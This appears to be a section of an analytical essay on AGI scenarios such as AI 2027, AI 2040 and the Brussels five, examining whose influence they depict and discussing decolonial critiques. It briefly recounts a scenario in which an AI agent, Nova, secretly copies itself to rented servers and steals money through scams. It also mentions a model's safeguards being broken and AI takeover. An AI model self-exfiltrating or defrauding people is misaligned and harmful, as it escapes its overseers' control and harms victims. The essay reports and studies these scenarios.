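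The Gulf monarchies come closest to having leverage in Aschenbrenner's account. They have the money and energy to host enormous data centres, but he fears that they could steal the AIs stored there or seize the machines in a crisis. He concludes that America should build at home, so he treats their leverage mainly as something to avoid. American campaigners don't appear in the account, but they constrain events through environmental reviews, which residents and environmental groups have long used to fight projects. Aschenbrenner complains that these reviews, along with climate commitments and slow permits, hold up the power supply for data centres, and he wants many of these obstacles removed. Office workers appear mostly as a measure of AI progress, because he expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that can take over their jobs.

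### Plan A: do other countries get a vote?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which things go much better. It is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although its six writers do predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the writers put the chance of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

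In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal in 2029. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how the deal works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They raise a shared limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s when AIs are about as able as the best human experts. Those AIs then spend years working on alignment. Around 2040, once everybody is confident that the AIs are safe, the AIs get the final say over such things as nuclear weapons.

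Alexander also explains that, as a rule of the exercise, America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves as they would in reality. The writers therefore had to work out carefully why China would sign, but they gave other countries less attention. At some point those countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", agreeing to follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander, who stresses that his opinions are his own, calls this "a nice gesture" and says that even it isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

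That fits badly with another part of the plan in *AI 2040*, which makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. A government with one of those companies on its territory could do a lot with AI, and might expect a proper vote. The deal also relies on chip factories in what Alexander calls "client states kept on very short leashes". One of them must be Taiwan, whose government might object to Chinese inspectors in its factories.

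The scenario's introduction gives the nations of the world a larger role than Alexander does, since it has them using open research to see what is going on and enforce limits. Whether they could block a decision is unclear, though Alexander's phrase "not-really-voting" suggests that they couldn't. If the United States and China can overrule an observer state that objects to raising the ceiling, its objection doesn't constrain them. Most of these nations are best described as "only affected".

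American citizens do better. Only 8 percent of them have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and voters have responded with a "citizen's dividend", a regular payment out of the proceeds of AI. In Alexander's account it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for the collapse in most prices. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* gives different figures, starting at $45,000 in 2032, and quotes the plan to pay it "to all American adults". Foreigners depend on whatever share their governments receive.

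The dividend could also help the deal survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, since voters who gained nothing from it could elect somebody who promised to end it. In that sense voters constrain the government even without threatening it. Their only leverage is their vote, because a workforce of 8 percent has little labour left to withhold. That leverage also depends on AI. The writers hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will advise voters and politicians and persuade them that the right policies are worth adopting. Voters who follow a reliable adviser are still choosing, but the plan works only if they mostly choose what its writers would have wanted.

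### Five futures written in Brussels

*Advanced AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the widest cast. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and each has two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote them to help policymakers prepare, without predicting which would come true.

Europe plays a real part in several of these scenarios, although it often loses. In an ending called "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies dominate AI and the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules. The companies threaten to reduce their services or leave, and after months of negotiation the EU waters the rules down. This success emboldens the companies to try the same tactic on American states. In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan and comes close to nuclear war with the United States. The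 EU and several neutral countries mediate and help set up inspections of data centres. The EU then argues that it cannot monitor what it doesn't understand, gets permission to develop advanced AI, and becomes a third power.

Among the larger countries of the Global South, India has the most visible part. In July 2028 China offers a pause in military AI, linked to its actions in the Taiwan Strait, and India and Britain rush to mediate between China and the United States. The United States refuses, and a month later China invades or blockades Taiwan, depending on the ending. India does not appear at all in most of these texts, but here it is still only a country affected by events, because the outcome would be the same without its mediation.

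Poorer governments have real power in just one ending, "Licensed Utopia". In 2031 the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that requires companies to have a licence to build advanced AI. Licensed companies pay a 25 percent tax, which the treaty countries share out according to population and development needs. The countries also cap the AIs' capabilities and can raise the cap only by a supermajority. In September 2032 they vote to raise it, and the public gets access to better models. If enough of the dozens of other countries are poor, together they could have blocked the increase. Özcan and colleagues don't name any of these countries or say how they voted, and no African or Latin American country appears by name in the five scenarios.

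Civil society is most effective in the "Diplomacy" scenario, where a digital forensics nonprofit helps stop an AI agent called Nova. Nova secretly copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams. Its developer is slow to react until the nonprofit's researchers recognise Nova's writing style in several scam campaigns. The developer and the government then shut the copies down, journalists uncover the details, and a frightened public demands action. The President asks companies to pause new releases, and governments call a summit.

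Elsewhere, public pressure achieves much less. In "Decentralised Mayhem", civil society groups call for regulation of freely downloadable AI and governments ignore them. A research collective then breaks the safeguards on one such model, which sets off a wave of hacking. If the collective counts as civil society, this is the second time in the set that civil society acts decisively, and the result is disastrous. People protest in several capitals, but thousands of people have already copied the model, so nobody can recall it. In the "Arms Race" scenario, protesters in several countries demand to know what their governments are building and "see little effect".

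The public succeeds in "Diplomacy" partly because Özcan and colleagues assumed it would. One of the scenario's starting assumptions is headed "Public concern drives government action". The other scenarios start from different assumptions, such as a race that overrides safety. The set helps readers see what follows if governments listen to the public, but not how likely governments are to do so.

Workers have no such scenario, and no trade union appears in any of the ten endings. Programmers lose their jobs, a few professors and engineers resign over military work, and a smear campaign targets a whistleblower. In two of the scenarios, unemployment rises most in places where labour law gives workers weak protection. Unions won many of the stronger protections, so past organising limits job losses even though nobody organises in either scenario.

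### Citrini and the spending of office workers

Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026. It is a warning about markets, written as a memo from June 2028. It is explicitly a scenario, not a prediction, but shares in several companies it mentioned fell after it came out.

In the memo, AI causes an economic crisis by working as well as its developers hoped. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend part of the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers buy less, as do many who fear losing their jobs next. Businesses that lose customers then cut costs by replacing more staff. Loans to software companies go bad, and lenders start to worry about the mortgages of people who used to earn excellent salaries. By June 2028, unemployment is above 10 percent and American shares have fallen 38 percent from their peak.

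White-collar workers matter more here than in any of the other texts because they account for so much consumer spending. They don't fit neatly into the four roles. Workers who lose their salaries are only affected, but those still employed can choose to save more, and when millions of households do, the crash gets worse. These households don't coordinate their saving or demand anything in return, so no employer could end the crisis by negotiating with them, as it might avert a strike by negotiating with a union.

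The memo does include organised protest. Demonstrators blockade the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic for weeks, while politicians in Washington argue over how to support people who have lost their incomes. The memo ends before the protests or the debate have much effect. It also describes the harm to India, whose software outsourcing firms lose contracts because AI agents are cheaper than Indian programmers. The rupee falls sharply, and the International Monetary Fund begins talks with the government. This is a rare attempt to follow what AGI would do to a particular country in the Global South, but the memo doesn't cover how India might respond.

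### The casts compared

The table leaves China out of the Global South and counts the staff of AI companies separately from other workers.

| Text and purpose | Who decides | Workers | Public and civil society | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age": hopeful vision | An unspecified "we" | Only affected | Only affected | Absent as countries |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*: hopeful vision | AI companies and a coalition of democracies | Only affected | Constrain: citizens demand treatments, dissidents weaken dictators | Decide on their own economies, but not on AI |
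| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*: prediction and call to action | US and Chinese governments, AI companies | Only affected | Constrain, through environmental rules | Only affected; Gulf states have some leverage |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*: recommendation | US and Chinese governments, later also AIs | Only affected | Constrain, as American voters | Mostly only affected |
| Özcan and colleagues, five scenarios: planning | US, China, AI companies, sometimes the EU | Only affected | Constrain in "Diplomacy", mostly only affected elsewhere | Constrain in one ending of ten |
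| Citrini, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*: warning | Companies that replace staff with AI | Make the crash worse, without organising | Only affected | India is only affected |

The column for workers varies least across the six texts, despite their different aims and politics. In all six, people outside the AI companies lose jobs, keep them or receive payments, but never change the outcome by organising. In *AI 2027*, too, the only workers with any leverage are OpenBrain's own staff.

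Poor countries are seldom missing altogether, but they usually appear as recipients of something on terms set by others. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2040* all offer them benefits in return for support or restraint, and all three proceed as if they had accepted. The history of Atoms for Peace gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because recipients may have plans of their own. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

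A slower pace leaves time for laws and treaties, but it doesn't always give outsiders a larger role. "Licensed Utopia" does give them one, with a treaty in 2031 and a vote the year after. In *AI 2040*, eleven years pass between the deal and superintelligence, yet other governments still have little to do except follow the rules. The extra time helps them only if the deal also gives them a vote that counts.

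## Who writes the scenarios, and what changes when others take part?

Workers and poor countries may have so little influence on events in these scenarios because they had so little part in writing them. People write most confidently about what they know, and reviewers can correct only the mistakes they notice. But the focus on a few actors may also reflect an honest judgement about who will matter, and a trade unionist or a Kenyan diplomat who studied the same evidence might agree. Exercises with a wider range of participants help somewhat to distinguish the two explanations.

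### The writers and their reviewers

Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo used to work on AI governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. Larsen did safety research at MIRI and founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting contest, and Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard. The same four wrote *AI 2040* with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, according to a forum discussion, *AI 2040 Plan A thread*.

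*AI 2027* reflects its writers' experience and is most detailed about the kind of company where Kokotajlo worked. Its one effective staff protest, which keeps OpenBrain's chief executive in his job, closely resembles events at OpenAI in November 2023, when almost all the staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman. The writers' published biographies mention no work for a union or for the government of a poor country, and the scenario describes neither in comparable detail.

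Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The AI Futures Project meets that standard at least financially, since most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Sarma and colleagues also think AGI forecasting draws on too few disciplines, and would like to add econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems. Their list does not include people who have organised strikes or negotiated for small countries.

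*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games for planners, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts each in AI governance and in technical AI work. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, there were hundreds of reviewers. The page names about 80 of them without giving their jobs or countries, but many are well known in AI safety and AI policy. They don't all share the writers' views; Gary Marcus, for example, is a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near. The list also includes Anton Korinek, an economist who studies what AI may do to wages, but no prominent trade unionist.

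*AI 2040* drew on consultations with experts from AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists. These labels are broad, and a "policymaker" could be a minister in Delhi or a junior aide in Congress. A reviewer of the earlier scenario who had organised construction workers might have asked why nobody in the special economic zones of 2028 holds out for better terms, and an Indian official might have asked what India did after the summits failed.

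Scenario writers review each other's work. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the five Brussels scenarios, is a named reviewer of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland in turn advised the Brussels team, and Kokotajlo commented on the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. So when these texts agree that workers will not affect the outcome, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the writers had worked separately.

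### Who gets a seat

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses any two policy actions it can think of and decides how to use its research effort. Teams don't know each other's choices until a facilitator works out all the results together and narrates them. Some outcomes depend on dice rolls, and each team's scores for money and for military, cyber and soft power affect whether it gets what it wants.

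When an actor has a seat in the game, a player spends the whole game thinking about what that actor wants and how to get it. Actors without a seat do only what the rules, the facilitator or another player's plan requires. A rival company with a seat can therefore surprise the other teams, but a dockers' union without one can do so only if the facilitator thinks of it.

Taiwan suffers most from this arrangement. At a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in about a third of the more recent games, China invades Taiwan and takes over its chip factories to get computing power. The usual teams don't include Taiwan, so nobody has the job of bargaining with the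 US and China or threatening to shut the factories before an invasion.

Voters have more influence despite having no seat, because the game includes American presidential elections. The American team often spends the turns before an election trying to win it, and a change of president can wreck agreements with other countries. So an actor without a seat can still constrain the others if the designers write it into the rules.

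The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and has room for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027, at the point in the scenario when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project says past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Its call for a games developer, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, lists the American president, China and the head of a leading AI company as examples of roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a game he played with about a dozen people. The President and a chief of staff sat across the table, one man played the whole "AI safety ecosystem", and Adler played the AI, whose values depended on a roll of the dice.

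Civil society does have a role here, but it goes to the part that the designers know best. Some games also have a player for Europe. None of these descriptions mentions a player for workers, the general public or a government in the Global South. In one game, Brazil declined to support a Chinese treaty proposal because it was afraid to oppose the United States. The real Brazil might do the same, but a player whose only task was to get Brazil the best deal would probably have asked both sides what they would offer for its support.

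Adler explains that the organisers gave each player a character with influence over AI development. That is sensible with only 14 places, but it makes the exercise a poor test of who has influence. The designers decide which characters matter, those characters produce the events, and the events help inform a scenario in which the same characters matter. The roles in the exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential* are even narrower, because all the players advise the American president on a national security crisis.

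Giving the existing roles to different people may not help much. Many players of Intelligence Rising were already worried about AI safety, and five of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where such worries are common. Yet no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. People who disapproved of racing still raced when they played a company in a race. A union official in the same role might well do so too, so adding new roles would probably change the story more than finding new players for the existing ones.

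The new player would still need to understand the role. A student in Oxford who plays Nigeria will mostly express their own ideas about the country. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 6 elsewhere in Europe, 1 in Singapore and 8 online. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable in Western roles, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that even their confident performances were accurate.

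Adding a player to the game also requires new rules. If the dockers' player calls a strike, somebody has to decide how many dockers join it and how long the chips stay on the ship. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decides. The game's three facilitators helped design it and acknowledge that they push its story in particular directions. Some wargames leave these rulings to a separate group of adjudicators, called a white cell. Someone who has run a real strike might be more useful as an adjudicator than as a player.

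### Unions in the room

Unions were well represented at a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026, hosted by the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, and it now has many civil society members. The Windfall Trust works on ways to share the wealth that AI creates. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 people took part. About a third came from industry, including the leading AI companies. Most of the rest came from unions and civil society groups, and several guests came from multilateral and development institutions.

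The participants considered two versions of 2030, which Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes in more detail. In the "Slow" version, AI improves more and more slowly. It harms workers through short hours, contract work and unsteady pay, but without the jump in unemployment that would normally make governments act. In the "Fast" version, AI and robotics improve more quickly than they do now, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and asset owners collect the gains before tax and welfare systems can adapt.

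The organisers also provided a starter list of recommendations. Small groups revised and added to it, then voted on which ideas seemed most promising. One track dealt with the United States and the other with the rest of the world.

In the American track, participants favoured taxes on AI wealth, wider collective bargaining, public services that don't depend on having a job, more generous unemployment insurance and much more training. The global track's favourites included open AI models trained on local data, government purchasing rules that protect workers, and a say for workers in how AI is developed and used. Collective bargaining changes nothing in *AI 2027* or in the six texts compared with it, so its place among the favourites suggests that the choice of participants affected the recommendations.

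The two tracks also disagreed about training. American participants generally wanted it in both futures, while those in the global track tended to think it most useful in the slow one and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the fast one. The global track was also especially wary of funding such programmes with loans, because many countries are already deep in debt. Some of these differences probably reflect who took part, but the tracks also discussed different economies, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

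The workshop did not test whether unions would change the predictions. A steering committee with members from several sectors had helped to develop the two futures, but most participants received them already written. They were asked to work backwards from these to what people should start doing in 2026, not to consider whether a wave of strikes in 2028 might turn "Fast" into "Slow". The Windfall Trust planned a fuller report on the scenarios for autumn 2026, and participants' comments could still affect the events in that report.

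The wide membership did not simply favor slowing AI down. In the global track, the strongest resistance was to a proposal to pause AI agents already in use and review their effects. Participants preferred to deal with the risks before deployment. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars attributing views to particular participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the resistance came from companies, unions or both. Many participants also feared that their solutions were too small for the "Fast" future.

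### Wider panels and narrower questions

The Centre for Future Generations did ask outsiders about events when it prepared its five scenarios, but it asked a narrower group. Its 20 experts came from academia, civil society and government. It excluded people with direct ties to industry in order to keep out commercial interests. Most of the experts it names worked at think tanks and research organisations, and none came from a union. (The British government made a different choice for Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which involved experts from government, academia and industry.)

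In the first draft, the arms race between the United States and China led to acute conflict. Some of the experts commented that the two countries might instead act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so the Centre wrote both endings. Consultation can therefore change the events a scenario predicts when organisers ask about those events.

The Centre's earlier choice of core factors had more effect on the roles of workers and the public. The Centre began with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine. Each of the nine either happens or does not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. This method is called morphological analysis.

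The Centre left public backlash and job loss out of its final nine factors. It classed backlash as "upstream", because it would act through other factors such as a safety treaty, and job loss as "downstream", because it would follow from what AI can do. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but together they exclude from the framework a chain from lost jobs to public anger to a treaty, which a labour organiser might regard as the main story. Public anger appears in the finished scenarios, but the team didn't vary it systematically, as it did with factors such as America's lead over China.

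The definitions of these two factors also leave out most of the world. Backlash means that more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely, and job loss means a rise in American unemployment. If every programmer in India lost their job and every voter in Brazil turned against AI, neither event would meet these definitions. The Centre's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* does warn that many people underestimate how much societies may resist the changes AI brings.

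The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, has consulted people from many more countries. Di Berardo (2026) describes the three phases of its AGI study in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*. First, 55 leaders in the field from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia answered 22 questions. Then 225 experts from 65 countries assessed possible regulations and five models of global governance in a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can see others' answers and revise their own. The third phase produced five scenarios running to 2035.

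Some of these scenarios give international institutions a much larger role than *AI 2027* does. In one, the United Nations leads a system for governing AGI, and in another, "Too Little, Too Late", institutions fail. The project's recommendations include a UN convention on AGI and a dedicated UN agency. Poor countries would normally have votes in such bodies, so they could constrain events in a way they can't when two governments make a private deal.

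The involvement of 65 countries may not explain the UN's central place. The Millennium Project has had links with the UN system since it began in the 1990s, and its organisers might have put the UN at the centre whoever answered the survey. They had leaders from a few rich or powerful places answer the opening questions about AGI, then brought in experts from the rest of the world for the questions about how to govern it. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) summarises an interview in which Jerome Glenn, the project's director, urges both governments and civil society to take part in foresight exercises.

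AGI scenarios led from Africa, Latin America or South Asia are much harder to find. The nearest example may be from a small group that met in India in the summer of 2025, although its exercise is about election misinformation, not AGI. The group's article, *Rehearsing the Future*, criticises tabletop exercises as expensive and mostly reserved for elites, and offers a free, AI-powered online version for one player. The *AI 2027* team has also considered an online game in which language models play the other characters, which would make extra seats almost free. But a language model playing Kenya's labour minister would rely on what people have already written about Kenya, and might leave out what they left out.

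### Can a delegate speak for a continent?

The people at a workshop may not represent anyone. In Washington, the hosts chose the participants. Members can at least vote out a union president, whereas a charity's director may answer only to a board and donors. But most workers in poor countries have informal jobs and no union. Under the Chatham House Rule, union members must also rely largely on their delegate's own account of what he or she said in their name.

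Time is another obstacle. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its scenarios, and some of the experts it wanted could not join or dropped out. A union with three staff and a wage dispute to settle would find it even harder to take part for that long.

When scenario writers recommend who should pay for lost jobs, they need to include people with some right to speak for the workers who would lose them. For a prediction, it is enough to include people who know how dockers, voters or finance ministers behave, even if nobody elected those people as representatives. A retired manager who spent 20 years breaking strikes might improve a forecast of strikes more than a newly elected union president would.

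New participants may not want what their hosts expect. Barkett writes that people in the Global South tend to put more weight on precaution, fair distribution and local control than the technical communities that build AI. That may be true of particular groups, but in international polls, people in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand have repeatedly been more hopeful about AI than Americans. Including more people from the Global South could therefore produce a scenario in which AI spreads faster.

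Barkett also argues that deliberation is harder when the developers themselves do not know what they are building, a problem that inviting a wider range of people would not solve. Residents who object to a dam can study the plans, but outsiders depend on a few companies for most of what they know about advanced AI, and those companies can't say reliably what their next system will do. In Barkett's account, journalists, critics and regulators were better able to challenge the industry's version of the future for earlier digital technologies.

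Nobody knows what will happen with AGI. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to agree on detailed rules for it, but less so for scenario writers, who write scenarios because of that uncertainty. It also weakens the case for leaving the work to insiders, since they are guessing too. And some of the missing knowledge has little to do with AI. A port worker knows how long a port can stay shut, and a finance minister knows what the government would want in return for land and electricity.

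## What do decolonial critics object to?

Decolonial critics question whether AGI should be the main subject of scenario workshops, and who decided that it should, so inviting more people to the workshops would not be enough to satisfy them. Their writing often makes four claims without distinguishing them: that scenarios omit most of humanity, that they treat one region's idea of intelligence and progress as everybody's, that they present poor countries as recipients of help, and that all this narrows the range of futures people try to bring about. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

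### Colonial patterns without colonies

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) provide much of the critics' vocabulary in *Decolonial AI*. Two of them worked at DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Their central term is "coloniality", the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule ends. For example, a former colony may still export raw materials to its old ruler, teach in the ruler's language and follow its technical standards. The theory distinguishes metropoles, which hold most of the power, from peripheries, which hold less and dispute the metropole's right to shape their lives. They suggest that technology companies can be metropoles too.

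Their examples come from AI that already existed in 2020. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because both countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of risky or unethical research to places with fewer safeguards, and say the company intended to use the tools later in British and American elections. The dates fit that claim better for Nigeria than for Kenya, which voted after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory.

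Decolonial critics say little about AGI. They complain that the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a 2017 AI conference, concentrated on autonomous weapons and AGI safety without recognising that such dangers reach conflict zones in developing countries first. But they offer decolonial theory as a method of foresight, because people who know how earlier technologies reached poor countries may notice problems with the next one in time. Later papers, such as *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), apply similar concerns to AGI itself.

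Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that people who use decolonial theory can end up speaking for oppressed people who never asked them to, and that the theory can reduce the world to "the West and the rest". China shows the problem with that division. Foreign powers forced unequal treaties on it in the nineteenth century, but in most AGI scenarios it is now one of the two countries whose decisions matter.

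### Are most people missing?

Most of the scenarios compared earlier mention poor countries, so the claim that scenarios omit most of humanity is often false if taken literally. The claim that these countries seldom affect what happens is better supported.

Quiroga Rodríguez (2024) criticises Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in *Critical analysis of a militaristic approach in the context of AGI*. The criticism draws on Boaventura de Sousa Santos, a Portuguese sociologist who argues that Western institutions present their own knowledge as universal and make other kinds invisible. Quiroga Rodríguez argues that Aschenbrenner's plan to preserve American superiority continues this habit, moves decisions from democratic bodies to military and technical ones, and ignores communities with a history of colonisation.

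The article is a short opinion column by a self-described European antimilitarist, and it leaves much unargued. Quiroga Rodríguez calls excluding these communities "counterproductive" as well as unjust, but gives no example of something they know that would change the plan. Aschenbrenner would share AI's peaceful benefits with countries that agree not to build superintelligence, so he does not neglect the rest of the world as entirely as the column suggests. The column's most concrete worry, that Europe will come to depend on American technology, is reasonable but is not about the Global South.

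Quiroga Rodríguez also accepts much of the forecast, and the column praises Aschenbrenner's first-hand knowledge and recommends the book as essential reading. Quiroga Rodríguez objects to what Aschenbrenner wants America to do, so the disagreement is more about justice than accuracy.

Forecasters have an obvious reply to the complaint about omission: to describe who has power is not to approve of it. An epidemiologist who predicts that a disease will mostly kill poor people is not recommending that it should. Decolonial theory even gives some reason to expect a narrow cast. If metropoles set the rules, a realistic scenario ought to show them doing so. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries will have to bargain with whichever country supplies most of their AI software, China or the United States, and become its economic dependants.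 *AI 2027* could almost serve as an illustration. (The reply is no use to Aschenbrenner where he is recommending a policy, or to the writers of *AI 2040*.)

However, decolonial theory also describes resistance. Mohamed and colleagues draw on historians who stress that colonised people changed opinion in the colonising countries through revolt and organisation. In 1938, a forecaster listing the people with power over Africa and South Asia would have named mostly officials in London and Paris. Thirty years later, nearly all of the British and French empires had gone. An AGI scenario in which people in the periphery never do anything unexpected could be inaccurate in the same way.

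The strength of this objection depends on the timescale. The end of those empires took decades and followed a world war, while the decisive events of *AI 2027* take less than three years. The objection is stronger against *AI 2040*, which leaves eleven years between the deal and superintelligence. To apply it to the shorter scenario, critics would need cases in which poorer countries quickly changed what a great power or an AI company did. Mohamed and colleagues mention the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they felt it did not represent their interests. The three countries showed independence, but the declaration went ahead without them.

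### Whose idea of intelligence?

The claim about intelligence has three premises: that definitions of AGI contain value judgements, that those judgements come mainly from one region, and that scenario writers pass them off as neutral or universal. *Unsocial Intelligence* supports the first premise well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that to call something intelligent is both to describe and to praise it, as with "healthy", so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide what deserves praise.

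The tests proposed for human-level AI show how much these decisions vary. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, would send a robot into an average American home to make coffee. The task might take longer in an Ethiopian home, where making coffee can begin with roasting the beans. Most researchers also test one system working alone, although people solve many problems in groups.

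Other traditions understand intelligence differently. In parts of Zambia, people expect an intelligent child to be responsible towards others as well as quick-thinking. By that standard, an AI that outsmarted everybody but served only its owner would not be fully intelligent.

The premise that current definitions belong to one region has less support. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present the value judgements as choices on which people can legitimately disagree, and many of the objections they collect come from Western feminists, disability advocates and psychologists. The Chinese and Indian governments care about economic output at least as much as OpenAI does. To support the premise, critics would need evidence that people's views of what AI is for differ more between regions than within them.

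Even if all three premises are true, they don't undermine most forecasts. An AI that can design a weapon or run a company will matter to Zambians whether or not they call it intelligent, and *AI 2027* could replace "AGI" with a list of tasks without changing its plot. The definition matters more for justice than for forecasting, because people who build towards a goal, or ask governments to pay for it, should be able to say whose goal it is.

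One assumption discussed in *Unsocial Intelligence* affects how accurate the scenarios are. Many AI researchers treat intelligence as skill in achieving whatever goals a system has. On this view, a very intelligent machine could devote itself to making paperclips, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, or to the aims of Agent-4. On another view, intelligence includes the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. If AIs got better at judging goals as they became more capable, takeover would be less likely. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this mainly as a choice about which machines people want. But it is also a question about how real systems turn out, which a definition can't settle, because a system that was very good at everything except choosing its goals would be dangerous whether or not people called it intelligent.

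People who worry about extinction can also point out that some dangers are universal. If AI kills everybody, it kills people in Lagos as well as in San Francisco, whatever they believe about intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses such warnings as a Western preoccupation, but it does not answer the demand for a say. It arguably strengthens that demand, because people in Lagos would share a risk that others chose to run. They might also weigh the risk differently. A country that loses many children to malaria might accept more danger in return for faster cures, or it might decide that it already faces enough dangers. Disasters short of extinction, such as a war over chips or the collapse of an export industry, would not affect everyone equally.

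### From "underdeveloped areas" to AI finance ministers

Barkett's finding that poor countries appear in company leaders' essays as beneficiaries, not authors, reminds many critics of the history of "development". They often date that project to January 1949, when President Harry Truman promised in his inaugural address to share American technical knowledge with "underdeveloped areas". The critics argue that this phrase reduced very different societies to a single condition, that of not yet being like America. In their view, it also implied that poor countries mainly lacked knowledge, which made foreign experts the natural solution and drew attention away from conquest, forced labour and the terms on which those countries traded.

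Amodei's proposal for "AI finance ministers" closely matches what decolonial critics object to. He expects better economic decisions to produce half of the growth he hopes for, so his plan assumes that bad decisions do much to hold poor countries back. That is surely true of some countries, but even the best available decision might do little for a country whose income depends on the world price of copper.

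Critics also question what the AI would advise. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), the South African researchers McKenna and Tshuma gave identical prompts, some of them about development, to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. They argue that the answers reproduced Western-centric frameworks. The study is small and exploratory, and a conventional answer about development can still be correct. But if dozens of finance ministries used AI advisers trained on similar material, any shared mistake would reach all of them at once.

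The critics also assume that help designed without its recipients tends to fail or do harm. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the failure of development projects to paternalism, faith in technical fixes and schemes that include poor people on exploitative terms. They want communities to help design the AI systems that affect them. But they don't compare projects designed with and without recipients' help, and they would need that comparison to support the assumption. The historical record is mixed. The campaign against smallpox depended heavily on outside money, vaccine and expertise, and it wiped out the disease.

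A scenario in which poor countries only receive AI will leave out the new uses people there find for it, so this part of the critique concerns accuracy as well as justice. Kenya's mobile money service, M-Pesa, suggests this objection, which is better than one based on failure. The British telecoms company Vodafone developed M-Pesa with money from the British aid budget, and its first trial was meant to help people repay small loans by phone. Customers began using it to send money to each other, so the Kenyan operator Safaricom launched it in 2007 mainly for that purpose. Mohamed and colleagues use the historian David Edgerton's term "creole technologies" for inventions that find a new and distinctive use away from where they began.

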